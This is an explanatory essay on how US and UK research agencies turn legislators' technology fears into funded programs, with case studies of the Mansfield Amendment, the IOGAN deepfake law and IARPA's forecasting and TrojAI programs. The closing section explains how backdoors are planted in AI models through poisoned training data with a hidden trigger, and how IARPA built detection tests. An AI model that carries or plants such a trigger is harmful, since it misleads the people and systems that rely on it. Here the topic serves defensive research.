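# How Program Managers Turn Legislators' Technology Fears into Funded Research

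## Who decides what public research money buys

Governments often respond to an alarming technology by paying for research on it. A legislature approves the money and describes broadly what it wants, but it rarely names the experiments. Those choices are mostly made by program managers, the officials who design research programs and decide how to spend their money. The US National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds university science, calls them program officers, and Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) calls them Programme Directors.

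When a legislature funds research out of fear of a technology, politicians set the agency's mandate in a law, a budget or an accompanying document. Program managers then decide much of what the mandate leaves open. Agency directors, outside reviewers and the White House also have a say, and the influence of each varies a lot between agencies.

### From law to laboratory

In the United States, federally funded research needs both an authorization from Congress, which permits the activity, and an appropriation, which provides the money. Congress can pass either without the other. In *Hard Times at the National Science Foundation*, Widder (2026) writes as a career advocate for the agency but faults authorization bills that loaded it with obligations without providing the money to meet them. Separate committees handle the two decisions. For the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA),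 the Pentagon's funder of high-risk research, the House and Senate Armed Services Committees handle authorization and the Appropriations Committees handle the money. DARPA puts its fiscal 2026 budget at $4.322 billion.

The president proposes a budget first, and Congress can ignore it. For fiscal 2027, the White House requested about $4 billion for NSF. A House subcommittee recommended $7 billion, compared with $8.75 billion enacted the year before, according to *House Subcommittee Advances FY27 Budget for NSF* (2026), a bulletin from FABBS, a federation of behavioral and brain science societies. The request can also signal which topics the White House favors. The fiscal 2026 request prioritized artificial intelligence, quantum information science and NSF's technology directorate, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The National Science Foundation (NSF)*.

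Appropriators can also protect parts of an agency's budget. According to the American Institute of Physics, the fiscal 2026 bill for NSF barred the agency from cutting any directorate (a division that covers a group of sciences) by more than 5% from its fiscal 2024 level. Appropriators put milder instructions in the report that accompanies a spending bill. Agencies usually follow this report language, although it is not normally law.

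The money then goes into an agency budget whose categories may be very broad. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency* (2021), a briefing for members of Congress, traces DARPA's funds to a research account in the annual defense appropriations act. In fiscal 2021, 15% of DARPA's funding went to basic research, 39% to applied research and 44% to advanced technology development. Outsiders cannot see even this breakdown for the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), DARPA's counterpart for the spy agencies. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Intelligence Planning, Programming, Budgeting, and Evaluation (IPPBE) Process*, the detailed justifications for national intelligence spending are classified documents for the congressional intelligence committees.

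Next the agency divides its budget into programs, each a set of projects with a shared technical goal, a time limit and a cost. A DARPA manager has to convince the head of a technical office, and then the agency's director, to approve a proposed program. *DARPA's Process for Creating New Programs*, by Cheney and Van Atta, reproduces eight questions the manager should be able to answer, written by George Heilmeier when he was director in the 1970s. They cover what the manager is trying to do (with "absolutely no jargon"), who cares, how much it will cost, and what mid-term and final "exams" will check for success, among other things. None of the eight concerns what Congress asked for, so a manager who has a mandate to meet has to raise it in the answer to "who cares?"

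After a program is approved, the agency publishes a solicitation that describes what research it will fund and how staff will judge proposals. This document turns a vague concern into specific tasks and measurements. Universities, companies and laboratories apply, and the winners, called performers, are paid to do the research. DARPA runs no laboratories of its own. In fiscal 2020, industry carried out 62% of its research by value and universities 18%. According to *IARPA*, Bonvillian's study of how that agency adapted DARPA's methods, IARPA sends about a third of its funds to universities and another third to small firms.

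Review continues for as long as a program is funded. DARPA managers set milestones before a program starts and check progress against them. Every six months, IARPA's senior staff re-examine every program with outside technical experts and the intelligence agencies that might use the results. IARPA typically drops at least one research team per phase and sometimes ends the whole program.

### Four agencies compared

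The United States created DARPA in 1958, in large part because the Soviet Union had launched Sputnik the year before. The fear was of falling behind a rival, not of what a technology might do. NSF had calmer origins, growing out of Vannevar Bush's 1945 report on the future of American science, as Stone (2026) recounts in *NSF Leadership in a New Golden Age of Science*. IARPA combined research units from three intelligence agencies, according to Defense One's *The future of intelligence* (2008), and its first permanent director, Lisa Porter, had worked at DARPA. The UK Parliament created ARIA through an Act of 2022, and the agency opened the next year.

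| | DARPA | IARPA | NSF | ARIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Founding date and reason | 1958, after Sputnik | 2007, to bring DARPA's methods to intelligence | 1950, to support basic science | 2023, to back research too risky for ordinary grant bodies |
| Budget | $4.322 billion (fiscal 2026) | No public figure | $8.75 billion (fiscal 2026) | £800 million at the start, spread over several years |
| Who picks the problem | Program manager, with the director's approval; sometimes the director or the Pentagon | Program manager, with the director's approval | Researchers in open competitions; NSF in directed ones | Programme Director, with approval from ARIA's leadership |
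| Who picks the performers | Program manager; peer review is optional | Program manager, who leads the proposal review | Program officer, relying mainly on outside reviewers | Programme Director |
| How long program staff serve | Three to five years | Three to five years | Permanent staff, plus scientists on temporary loan | Fixed terms of a few years |
| Who can stop a program | Manager and director together; Congress | Senior staff at six-monthly reviews; Congress | NSF's leadership; Congress | ARIA's leadership; ministers can give orders only on national security grounds |

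These arrangements are not always followed in practice. IARPA offers a three-to-five-year term in a vacancy notice on USAJOBS, the federal hiring site, and DARPA usually offers the same, but one DARPA manager who built up research on spintronics (electronics that exploit the spin of electrons) stayed for twelve years. Political leaders also intervene. In April 2026, IARPA released five AI programs "in alignment with" the national intelligence director's plan for her office, which houses IARPA (IARPA, 2026). In July, her acting successor announced a 30% staff cut at that office, according to *Pulte announces 30% ODNI staff reduction hours before Clayton vote* (DiMolfetta, 2026). By then, the Trump administration had dismissed the entire National Science Board, which oversees NSF. In Scientific American's *Entire NSF science advisory board fired by Trump administration*, one ousted member wondered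 whether the White House or scientists would now direct the agency.

### The ARPA model and peer review

DARPA's way of working is called the ARPA model, after the agency's original initials. Its core is the discretion of program staff to choose problems and performers and to change course. In a 2018 paper quoted in the review essay *ARPA and SCI*, Azoulay and colleagues define the model by flexible administration and by program directors' authority to design programs, select projects and actively manage them.

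In 2021 DARPA had about 100 program managers and an annual budget of roughly $3 billion, or about $30 million per manager. About a quarter of the managers leave every year. DARPA says this turnover is a strength because people with short terms come to get something done rather than to build a career. Critics reply that the agency forgets what it has already tried and funds it again. Managers may consult peer reviewers but need not. The office head and the director must approve starting or ending a project, though the Congressional Research Service judges that program managers have more influence over these decisions than those at other federal research agencies.

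Program managers do not always originate the work they run. Cheney and Van Atta examined nine DARPA cases and found no single process. One case, an AI program called the Personalized Assistant that Learns, began with Tony Tether, DARPA's director in the 2000s, who wanted computers that could reason and learn from experience. He hired Ron Brachman to run the relevant office. Brachman talked to AI researchers, held a workshop, and settled on a virtual assistant that could schedule meetings and retrieve information. When the leading team proposed to integrate many branches of AI, Tether rejected the proposal and demanded a focus on learning, which also changed the program's tests. The program manager, David Gunning, arrived only after the proposals were in. The program's size later attracted attention in Congress, which threatened to cancel it until Brachman and others persuaded it not to. Apple's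 Siri was one offshoot of the program.

NSF traditionally gives its staff less say over what gets funded. In its open competitions, scientists propose their own questions, other scientists in the field assess each proposal, and a panel of them usually meets to discuss and rank the proposals. The program officer then recommends awards. The argument for this process, called peer review, is that specialists in a field are the best judges of quality. As of 2021, NSF staff generally inherited existing programs and chose projects mainly by the panel's rankings.

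One line of research passed through both systems. Gunnar Carlsson, a Stanford mathematician, had NSF money for pure topology, the mathematics of shape. Benjamin Mann, an NSF program director, arranged for him to lecture on possible uses in data analysis and made sure that Douglas Cochran, a DARPA manager, attended. Cochran liked the idea and found exploratory funds for it. The early results were impressive. Mann moved to DARPA in 2004 and won approval for a full program.

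The gap between the two systems has since narrowed. In a December staff memorandum, NSF (2025) lowered the minimum number of reviews per proposal from three to two, allowed an NSF employee to supply one of the two in rare cases, and let program officers recommend an award without a panel discussion. NSF attributed the changes to a backlog from a 43-day government shutdown and a smaller workforce. By February 2026, it had 65% of the staff it had a year earlier (Cobb, 2026, *NSB Receives Update on NSF Restructuring and Changes to Merit Review*). Stone has since announced trials of "Golden Tickets", which let a single reviewer champion a proposal that a panel might turn down. He also wants more prizes and challenges in which NSF sets the objective and researchers choose the method, which would shift some of the choice of problem from researchers to the agency.

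### Who knows what

Public research funding involves what economists call the principal-agent problem. A principal hires an agent who knows more about the job and does not want exactly the same thing. A car owner who cannot tell whether the brakes need replacing has this problem with a mechanic. In public research the problem occurs twice, because legislators know less than the staff they instruct, and the staff know less than the researchers they fund.

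Legislators can know far less about a program than the staff who run it. The historians Roland and Shiman asked DARPA staff whether any document in Strategic Computing, a large program of the 1980s, could be accepted at face value. *ARPA and SCI*, a review of their book, reports that the staff could not think of one. In the staff's view, every document distorted reality in some way, "always in pursuit of some greater good". This was only one program, and an old one, but legislators rely mostly on documents. In 2015 Congress also repealed a requirement that DARPA submit a strategic plan every two years describing its long-term goals and the programs that served them.

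Staff can also keep an embarrassing project from scrutiny by canceling it. During the Vietnam War the agency paid for work on a "mechanical elephant" for jungle transport. The agency's director, Rechtin, called it a "damn fool" project and ended it before Congress could examine it. That was surely the right decision, but it left Congress no chance to ask how the project had started.

Agencies have several ways to narrow the gap between staff and researchers. Bonvillian found that IARPA often sets several teams the same task, scores them on common measures, and spends about a quarter of its budget on independent testing. Its managers also call each team every two weeks and read a written report from each every month. NSF relies on other researchers to judge what its staff cannot. These reviewers bring expertise, but also their field's preferences, and a panel may be able to identify the best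 science without knowing which proposal would address a legislator's concern.

### Two readings of discretion

On one reading, discretion lets staff drift from the mandate. Managers come from a research community, often fund people they already know, and may return to that community afterwards. Mann, for instance, left DARPA to become a vice president of the company Carlsson had founded on the research. The Congressional Research Service reports a concern that managers recruit their successors from the same networks, which could make ideas go stale. Even when acting in good faith, a manager who has spent twenty years in a field will tend to see a new mandate as a reason to fund that field, and a legislator who cannot follow the technical argument will find it hard to object.

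The other reading starts from the fact that a typical mandate contains little detail. Politicians can know that something frightens them without knowing which questions about it have answers, so somebody else has to find out. Stealth aircraft are a good example, although the worry came from the Pentagon rather than Congress. In the early 1970s defense planners feared that Soviet air defenses had become too strong to penetrate, and a senior official invited radical ideas. DARPA staff proposed a combat aircraft that radar could barely detect. Most contractors offered slight reductions in radar visibility, but the staff held out for a reduction by orders of magnitude. The Air Force saw limited value in such a plane. DARPA had left Lockheed off the list for the early studies, but Heilmeier, then DARPA's director, let the company join, and it won the contract. Test flights of its prototype in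 1977 led to the F-117A. If DARPA had simply taken orders from the Air Force, the prototype would probably not have flown when it did.

Stories like this deserve some skepticism because DARPA publicizes its successes more than its failures. Cheney and Van Atta acknowledge that this may have biased their choice of cases. One famous success also doesn't show whether staff pick better projects on average than a review panel would.

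Both readings can be true of the same agency, and even the same program. A practical way to tell them apart is to ask whether the answer to the research question, whatever it is, would give the politicians reason to worry more or less.

### Translation, dilution and redirection

Translation means turning a political worry into research questions whose answers would bear on it. Suppose a legislature hears that criminals are cloning people's voices to trick relatives out of money, and it votes $30 million for research on the dangers of synthetic speech. A program manager asks whether software on an ordinary phone can spot a cloned voice within ten seconds, and tests each research team's detector against cloning tools the team has never seen. Phone companies can use any detector that works. If none does, the legislature learns that it should look for protection elsewhere, perhaps in banking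 rules.

Dilution means counting work toward a mandate when the work is only loosely related to it or the agency would have funded it anyway. Suppose the agency had already planned to spend $8 million on speech recognition in noisy rooms, and its staff now report that work as part of the $30 million. The reported total is still $30 million, but only $22 million goes to research on cloned voices. Researchers can add to the problem by relabelling existing research, which means describing it in the words of the new priority without changing it.

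Redirection means moving money from the problem first named to a different one. The manager would be redirecting money by closing the detection teams after a year and spending the remaining $15 million on more natural synthetic voices for people who cannot speak. The new work may well be more valuable, but it would no longer address the fraud that worried the legislature. Dropping phone software to pay for hidden markers in cloned speech would change only the method, because the money would still be spent on the fraud problem.

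These definitions are easiest to apply when someone outside the agency voiced the worry first. As the case histories below show, some programs seem to have begun with agency staff, and a private donor helped to pay for one of them. When staff drafted the mandate, a close match between the mandate and the program is weak evidence that the mandate shaped the program, because the program may have come first.

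## How a legislator's worry becomes an instruction to an agency

A member of Congress who fears a technology can respond with anything from a new agency to a letter. That choice strongly affects how much program managers decide for themselves. The table ranks six common instruments by legal force, strongest first.

| Instrument | What binds the agency | What staff can reinterpret | Why a legislator would use it |
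|---|---|---|---|
| New agency or center | Its legal purpose and powers | Most of the research topics | It outlasts the members who wanted it |
| Statutory duty | The verb ("shall" or "may") and the subject named | Which projects count as that subject | It stays in force until Congress repeals it |
| Budget line or spending floor | The sum, usually for one fiscal year | Which projects to charge to the line | It comes with money |
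| Report language | Normally nothing in law, but appropriators expect compliance | Scale, timing and emphasis | It can be detailed, and committees can revise it every year |
| Required study | A deadline and a list of recipients | The content and conclusions | It is cheap and puts an answer on record |
| Letter or hearing | Nothing, short of a subpoena | Everything | A few members can arrange it quickly |

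The ranking is rough, because a one-year, $20 million budget line will change a program manager's plans more than a permanent duty with no funding.

### What the wording binds

A founding law may say little about research topics, as with ARIA, where Programme Directors choose the problems. Congress was more specific when it set up a statistics center inside NSF, listing what the center must measure, including research trends, the scientific workforce and the state of science education. This example comes from FABBS's *Relevant Statutes and Congressionally Directed Programmatic Activities* (2026), which matches the legal duties of NSF's social science directorate with the programs that carry them out.

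In the same list, the verb determines whether the agency has to act. Under the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022, NSF's director "shall" fund research on social media and mental health, but only "may" fund research on inflation. Another section of that law, according to the U.S. Code, says the director "shall encourage" grant recipients to update their account of their work's risks, a requirement that a reminder email would probably satisfy.

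How broadly a law defines the research matters just as much. One law requires NSF to fund fundamental research with "potential relevance to suicide", and gives the neural basis of human cognition as an example. Almost any grant in cognitive psychology would qualify. The duty is also "subject to the availability of appropriations", so it has no force in a year without money. NSF has a separate duty to support research on opioid addiction, for which FABBS lists standing programs such as Cognitive Neuroscience and Cultural Anthropology. NSF may well fund good opioid research through them, but we can't tell from the list alone whether the law led NSF to fund anything it would otherwise have turned down.

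A budget line or floor is harder to meet with existing work if it exceeds what the agency already spends. The limit on cuts to NSF's directorates, described earlier, is a floor of this kind, though it protects whole fields rather than research on a particular worry. But *Regular Appropriations Acts* (Stiff, 2021) explains that courts presume an appropriations act changes the law only for that fiscal year. Supporters therefore have to win these provisions again every year, and the same will be true of the AI items in the fiscal 2027 spending bills.

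Report language has less legal force than a statute, but it plays an "essential role" in how Congress considers spending bills, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Appropriations Report Language* (2021). It can appear in the reports that the House and Senate committees each write, and if the chambers settle their differences without a conference committee, it may also appear in an explanatory text in the Congressional Record, as Aherne (2023) notes in a later edition.

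Language in a committee report does not legally bind an agency that is spending a lump-sum appropriation. The Supreme Court applied this rule in *Lincoln v. Vigil* (1993), after the Indian Health Service closed a program for disabled Native American children in the Southwest. Congressional committees had mentioned the program in their reports, but Congress paid for it out of a lump sum and never named it in an appropriations act. The Court held unanimously that judges could not review the decision to close it. It added that an agency that ignores what Congress expects may face "grave political consequences". For a program manager, those consequences could come soon, because the same subcommittee will write next year's budget. Congress can also make report language legally binding by incorporating it in the bill itself.

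Studies, letters and hearings mostly produce information. A required study forces an agency to put something in writing by a set date, though staff can meet the deadline with a document that commits them to nothing. A letter does not guarantee a useful reply, but it shows an agency that members are watching. Policy Commons, a research library, lists one from a bipartisan group in Congress seeking clarity from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal standards agency, about its funding of AI safety research. If an agency is slow to answer, a committee can issue a subpoena. In February 2024 a House panel subpoenaed NSF because it "has not produced the highest priority documents" on its misinformation research, according to the Washington Examiner's *House weaponization panel subpoenas National Science Foundation over misinformation research* (2024).

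### The Mansfield Amendment

In 1969 Congress tried a much stricter rule. Mike Mansfield, the Senate majority leader, was worried about the military's hold on American science. The Pentagon was paying for a good deal of university research with no evident military use, and he thought civilian agencies, above all NSF, should pay for it instead. His amendment to the military procurement act for fiscal 1970 barred the Pentagon from spending any research money the act authorized on projects without a "direct and apparent relationship to a specific military function or operation". Congress also restricts how funds may be spent when it bans research outright.

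The strict wording lasted about a year. The first act became law on November 19, 1969, and its successor on October 7, 1970, according to US Code notes reproduced on CustomsMobile. The new act required only that research have, in the opinion of the Secretary of Defense, a "potential relationship to a military function or operation".

Each change gave staff more discretion. "Direct and apparent" became "potential", so a project could qualify even if nobody could yet see its use. The military function no longer had to be specific. Because the test was now the secretary's opinion, an outsider could hardly show that a project failed it. A still looser rule later entered the US Code, requiring only that research be of potential interest to the department.

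Even under the strict version, the Pentagon judged its own projects. Managers and researchers wrote statements of military relevance for work already under way, and the department's review ended only a small share of it. In 1971 a Stanford group led by Stanton Glantz, a graduate student, published a study comparing how researchers and the Pentagon described work done under the university's defense contracts. The researchers tended to describe basic science, while the Pentagon described military uses. The study is good evidence that one project can be justified in two very different ways, but weaker evidence of evasion, because the military may have had those uses in mind from the start. It also covers only one university.

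There is less evidence that the research itself changed. In 1972 DARPA handed its university materials laboratories to NSF, which was starting its own applied-research program around then. This was the kind of transfer Mansfield wanted, but the laboratories carried on under their new funder, so it is weak evidence that their research changed. Military support for university science was weak in the early 1970s, but it had stopped growing before the amendment, and tight budgets and campus protests against the Vietnam War were also reducing it. DARPA's sharpest turn toward practical results in AI came under Heilmeier, who became director in 1975, well after Congress had relaxed the rule.

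Scientists who lived through the period often blame the amendment for making the Pentagon wary of basic research for years afterwards. They may be right, since a manager who expects to defend every grant will probably avoid the ones that are hard to defend. That effect would be almost impossible to find in the records, because the avoided projects never started.

### Deepfakes before the law

Unlike Mansfield, who wanted to stop a kind of spending, Congress wanted to start spending to counter deepfakes, and DARPA had already begun. Its Media Forensics program, MediFor, started in 2016, more than a year before the word "deepfake" came into use. David Doermann, its first program manager, wanted software that could judge automatically whether someone had altered an image or video. The research teams looked for digital traces of editing, physical errors such as shadows that fell the wrong way,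 and conflicts with other information, such as sunshine in a video supposedly shot on a rainy day.

DARPA announced a successor, Semantic Forensics (SemaFor), in 2019. It extended the work to text and audio and focused on errors of meaning, such as a generated face with mismatched earrings. The teams also tried to work out where a fake came from and whether its maker meant harm.

So the research shaped the politics at least as much as the other way round. Doermann, by then at a university, testified about deepfakes to the House intelligence committee in June 2019. At another hearing that year, a witness showed members of the House science committee a video in which he had swapped the likenesses of two of their colleagues. Eddie Bernice Johnson, the committee's chair, described the video when the House debated its deepfake bill that December. She warned that there were "no sure-fire methods"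 of telling manipulated content from authentic content, and that national and economic security depended on being able to do so (Congressional Record, 2019). Frank Lucas, the senior Republican, said bad actors were already using disinformation to divide Americans.

The bill covered two different worries. Johnson was mainly concerned with a technical problem, footage that nobody could identify as fake. Lucas was partly concerned with disinformation in general, most of which doesn't require synthetic video.

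### What the IOGAN Act required

The *Identifying Outputs of Generative Adversarial Networks Act* (IOGAN Act) became law on December 23, 2020. A generative adversarial network (GAN) consists of two neural networks trained together. One produces fakes, the other learns to detect them, and each improves in response to the other. GANs were then the best-known way to make deepfakes.

The central duty is a single sentence. NSF's director "shall support" research, chosen by competition and merit review, on "manipulated or synthesized content and information authenticity". The Act then lists what that research "may include":

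- tools that detect manipulated content or verify that information is authentic;
- technical ways to identify such content, such as watermarks in generated media;
- social and behavioral research on how people engage with it;
- research on public awareness, including how to teach people to recognize it;
- awards coordinated with other agencies, including DARPA and IARPA.

Because of the word "may", NSF could satisfy the Act without funding any detectors. The list in the version the House passed in 2019 also mentioned the ethics of the technology, which the final Act omits.

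The Act separately required NIST to support research on the measurements and standards that detection tools would need. NIST also had to consult companies and academics and consider whether voluntary standards were feasible. The directors of NSF and NIST had a year to report to Congress on whether they could work with private companies on detection. The House's first version would have sent that report only to the science and commerce committees. The final Act added the two appropriations subcommittees that write the agencies' budgets, a sensible addition if the work was to receive money later. The Act did not require the agencies to publish the report.

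The Act did not authorize any sum of money. The best evidence about its cost is a Congressional Budget Office estimate printed in the report on the bill by the Senate Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation (2020). Using information from NSF, the budget office concluded that the Act would have no significant cost for the agency, because it was "already carrying out the required activities" through its existing grants. NIST would need ten more employees at an average of $175,000 a year each, and the joint report would cost less than $500,000. Spending would total $6 million over 2020–2025, nearly all of it for NIST, but only if Congress later appropriated the money.

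An earlier provision, in the annual defense authorization act, left much less doubt about what researchers had to produce. It let the director of national intelligence award up to $5 million in prizes for technology "to automatically detect machine-manipulated media", according to Mondaq, which republishes law firms' briefings. But this too was only an authorization.

### What NSF did in response

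On March 18, 2021, twelve weeks after the IOGAN Act became law, NSF published a solicitation for its Convergence Accelerator, a program that pushes research toward practical use. One of its two topics was Track F, "Trust & Authenticity in Communications Systems". According to NSF (2021), the main goal was to build prototypes that would support "increased citizen trust in public information of all sorts", such as health, climate and news. The suggested projects included software to detect misinformation, services to verify claims, and education for children and adults. The track's description mentions neither deepfakes nor the Act.

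Four years later, an NSF spokesman said the agency started Track F because Congress had used the IOGAN Act and spending bills to direct it toward problems of online "safety, ethics and adversarial influence", according to The Federalist's *After Trump's Election, Several NSF-Funded Censorship Tools Go Missing* (2025). The article is openly hostile to the program, but the statement came from NSF. It still calls for some caution, because by 2025 Republicans were accusing NSF of paying for censorship, which gave the agency a good reason to point to Congress.

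The solicitation suggests an earlier origin. It traces the Accelerator's tracks to themes from the program's own search for ideas and cites a 2020 workshop, also funded by NSF, on inauthentic behavior online. Most likely, staff already wanted a program on misinformation, which the Act and the funding bills made easier to justify.

Twelve Track F teams received up to $750,000 each for a first phase, and six of them later received $5 million each, for a total of up to $39 million. The Federalist describes ten of the twelve projects, including a dashboard that helps journalists find misinformation, an assistant that suggests replies in heated online discussions, and a system to support journalists and researchers. As the article describes them, none of the ten was built to detect fabricated video or audio.

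NSF also sent researchers a letter, *Inviting Proposals Related to Information Integrity to the Secure and Trustworthy Cyberspace Program*, asking for work on manipulated information. NSF wrote that the letter "does not constitute a new competition nor a new program". It directed applicants to an existing grant program and asked them to add a keyword, "IntegrityDCL", to their summaries, which would let someone count the proposals. This letter does not cite the Act either.

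Track F was probably lawful under the IOGAN Act, because "information authenticity" covers nearly all of it. It was a fair translation of Lucas's worry, which was about disinformation in general. But Johnson wanted a way to identify fake footage, and most of Track F was about other things. The success or failure of a dashboard for journalists, for example, would not show whether anyone can spot a deepfake. Congress had left the choice of scope to NSF's staff, who had a decent argument for the broader program, which is that a false sentence can do as much harm as a false video and costs less to make.

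Some federal money did go to detection. In *Trump Administration Cancels Scores of Grants to Study Online Misinformation*, Myers (2025) reports that the canceled awards included one at the Rochester Institute of Technology for a tool to detect videos and photos fabricated by AI. That project fits the first item on the IOGAN list almost exactly. NSF's duty to support such research was still in the US Code in March 2026, according to *NSF support of research on manipulated or synthesized content and information security* (2026), but that duty does not protect any particular grant.

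NIST's record is similar. Its best-known work on the subject, a 2024 draft on reducing the risks of synthetic content, responded to an assignment in an executive order, as NIST's *Develop a report on authenticating, labeling, or detecting synthetic content* explains. The order specified a product and its recipients, whereas the Act had given NIST a general duty on the same subject nearly three years earlier.

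### Narrow or broad

A narrow instruction is easy to check, but it goes out of date quickly. The IOGAN Act has GANs in its title and defines the term in detail. Within about two years, image generators based on a different method, diffusion, had overtaken GANs, so a duty limited to GANs would soon have covered little of the problem.

The Act's findings warn that techniques other than generative adversarial networks may produce similar fakes, and its main duty covers content regardless of the method that produced it. That wording has lasted. The drawback is that Congress defined "generative adversarial network" but not "manipulated or synthesized content", the phrase on which NSF's duty depends. Read literally, that phrase includes a holiday photo with brightened colors.

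Newer bills use newer terms. A bill introduced in April 2026 would have NIST set up task forces on identifying content made by "generative artificial intelligence", according to the American Institute of Physics (AIP). It would also require disclosures on such content, which is regulation rather than research. In June the House science committee advanced a package with measures on AI labeling, as Rep. Valerie Foushee's office announced in *Rep. Foushee-led Generative AI Labeling, Frontier AI Safety, and Data Center Measures* (2026). "Generative artificial intelligence" is a better term than "GAN" for now, but it still names a technology. A definition based on the harm, such as "audio or video that falsely appears to show a real person's words or actions", would probably last longer.

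A weak mandate is often recognizable before an agency spends anything. The law may provide no money, leave its main term undefined, require no account of what the agency funds, or impose a duty that existing work already meets. NSF's half of the IOGAN Act shows all of these signs to some degree. Congress did demand a report, but it was about partnerships with companies, and NSF never had to list the awards it counted toward the mandate. The existing work is the easiest sign to overlook because it appears in the cost estimate rather than in the law. When the budget office estimates that a new research duty will cost almost nothing, it is usually because the agency expects to change very little.

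Legislators sometimes knowingly accept a weak mandate. A bill with no money attached draws little opposition, and the House passed its version of the IOGAN Act by voice vote. Supporters can cite the law when they ask for money later. Researchers also have a serious objection to narrow instructions: Congress is bad at predicting which approach will work, and a law that names one may deprive a better one of funding.

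A drafter can meet most of that objection with a law that defines the harm, sets a minimum sum, and leaves the methods to program staff. Committees could name current techniques in report language, which they can change every year. The agency would publish an annual list of the awards it counts toward the duty, with each one's start date and a sentence on how its result would bear on the harm. Staff can write that sentence for almost any project, as the Pentagon's statements of military relevance showed, but they can't easily change the date. Readers could therefore use the dates to identify awards that began before the law passed and so are not a response to it.

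## Turning a worry into a test: IARPA's forecasting and hidden-backdoor programs

The IOGAN Act gave NSF a subject to study but no way to tell whether the research had worked. IARPA, by contrast, tends to start by choosing a common score on which it will judge its teams. With a score, managers can compare methods that have little in common and notice when no team is making progress. The score also determines what the original worry means in practice, because researchers with a deadline work on what is scored and neglect the rest.

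Testing was fairly easy in ACE, a forecasting tournament that IARPA ran from 2011 to 2015, because forecasts could be checked against events in the news. In TrojAI, a later program on sabotage hidden inside AI models, testers had to build the test cases themselves, which caused much of the difficulty.

### ACE and the Iraq failure

In October 2002 the US intelligence agencies concluded that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons. After the invasion, inspectors found no stockpiles of either. Congress reorganized the agencies in 2004, mainly in response to the September 11 attacks, and required regular checks on the quality of their analysis. It did not ask for research on forecasting; as far as the public record shows, that idea came from IARPA.

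Government Executive's *Predicting the Future May Be Easier Than You Think* (2016) places IARPA's forecasting program "in the wake of the Iraq intelligence failure". The synopsis in IARPA's *Aggregative Contingent Estimation (ACE) Program* (2010) begins with a more routine problem: analysts must forecast major events from limited data, and they usually rely on one expert or a small group. Staff had turned a notorious failure into a research question about whether better ways of combining many people's judgments would produce more accurate forecasts.

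It is hard to learn from a single estimate, because luck can make a careful analyst wrong or a careless one right. Econlib (2015) quotes a passage from the book *Superforecasting* about the common mistake of asking whether the Iraq judgment was reasonable but answering the easier question of whether it was correct. Luck matters much less over hundreds of questions, so IARPA needed many forecasts and a way to grade them.

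It chose the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. If a forecaster gives an 80% chance that a president will leave office by December, she scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if he leaves and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if he stays. Anyone who answers 50% to everything scores 0.25.

Exaggerating raises a forecaster's average penalty under this rule. If our forecaster answers 80% on many questions where 80% is the right probability, her average penalty is 0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.64 = 0.16. If she rounds up to 100%, she takes the maximum penalty of 1 on a fifth of the questions, and her average rises to 0.20. An analyst who had been certain that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction would also have taken the maximum penalty.

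Intelligence agencies chose more than 200 questions, on matters such as oil prices, clashes between China and Japan, and leadership changes in Russia and Zimbabwe, according to *Forecasting Tournaments* (2014), a paper by members of the winning team. Five academic teams recruited over 25,000 forecasters, who made more than a million predictions. IARPA wanted the teams to beat the plain average of a crowd by 20% in the first year, rising to 50% in the fourth. Philip Tetlock, the psychologist who co-led the Good Judgment Project, said in a class published by Edge (2015) that his team, unlike the others, beat the fourth-year target in year one and in every later year.

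*Superforecasting*, which Tetlock co-wrote, puts the margin over the control group at 60% in the first year and 78% in the second. IARPA dropped the other teams after two years, according to the excerpts in Slate Star Codex's *List Of Passages I Highlighted In My Copy Of “Superforecasting”*. These figures come from the winner, but IARPA's *HFC Proposers Day*, a briefing for a later program, also puts the improvement over benchmark methods at more than 50%. According to *Forecasting Tournaments*, the team's best algorithm was on the right side of 50% in 86.2% of its daily forecasts. This measure is easier to understand than a Brier score but much cruder, because it counts a forecast of 51% the same as one of 99%.

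The answer to ACE's question was yes, but it is less clear how far that addressed the worry about Iraq. The Iraq estimate concerned a hidden fact in a secretive country, whereas ACE needed questions that events would settle by a known date. ACE's score was also an average across questions, so it gave no extra weight to one where a wrong answer might start a war, and it did not measure whether anybody would use the forecasts. Samotin, Friedman and Horowitz (2022) found that ACE's methods and a related prediction market were often more accurate than traditional analysis, yet the intelligence agencies struggled to work them into their reports.

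### Who asked for TrojAI

A trojan, or backdoor, is a behavior that someone deliberately plants in an AI model and that stays dormant until a particular trigger appears. In the standard example, an attacker targets a model that reads traffic signs for a self-driving car by adding a few pictures of stop signs with yellow squares on them to the training data, labeled as speed limit signs. The model passes every ordinary test, but on the road, a yellow sticky note on a stop sign makes the car drive past without stopping. IARPA's public page for the program, *TrojAI*, gives an example closer to the agency's work, in which a model that sorts soldiers from civilians treats anyone wearing a certain military patch as a civilian.

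There is no public sign that a legislator asked for research on hidden backdoors in AI. The call for proposals, the U.S. Army Research Office's *Broad Agency Announcement for TrojAI* (2019), rests on the Pentagon's general authority to pay for research and on ordinary contracting law. Its footnotes cite technical papers, several published only months earlier. Jeff Alstott, TrojAI's first program manager, compared AI with the insecure computer systems of the 1970s and 1980s. "I'm trying to avoid us being permanently insecure in the AI world," he said, according to Route Fifty's *Building better AI* (2019).

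*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the program's final report, likewise says that IARPA set up the program "in anticipation" of more powerful models in critical systems. A congressional committee could have requested it privately, since much of the intelligence budget is classified, but the public accounts all suggest that the idea came from staff. Staff also acted early, since Reese and colleagues still knew of no hidden triggers in real use as of January 2026. When the program tried its detection methods on models from public repositories, it found no coordinated attack.

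IARPA first made the idea public in December 2018, according to Biometric Update's *IARPA Expands Research on Protecting AI Systems from Tampering* (2019). It briefed possible applicants in February 2019, published the call in May and started the planned two years of work in 2020. In 2022 the agency extended the program to cover more kinds of AI and to try removing trojans as well as detecting them. The research teams finished in December 2024, and the final report followed in January 2026.

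### Building the test

The most important design choice was to give detectors only the finished model. IARPA reasoned that many users get models from a vendor or a public website and can't inspect the training data, which may include up to a billion items. The call therefore ruled out methods that relied on training data or logs. It also ruled out comparing a model with a copy known to be clean, trying every possible trigger, and having a person make the final judgment.

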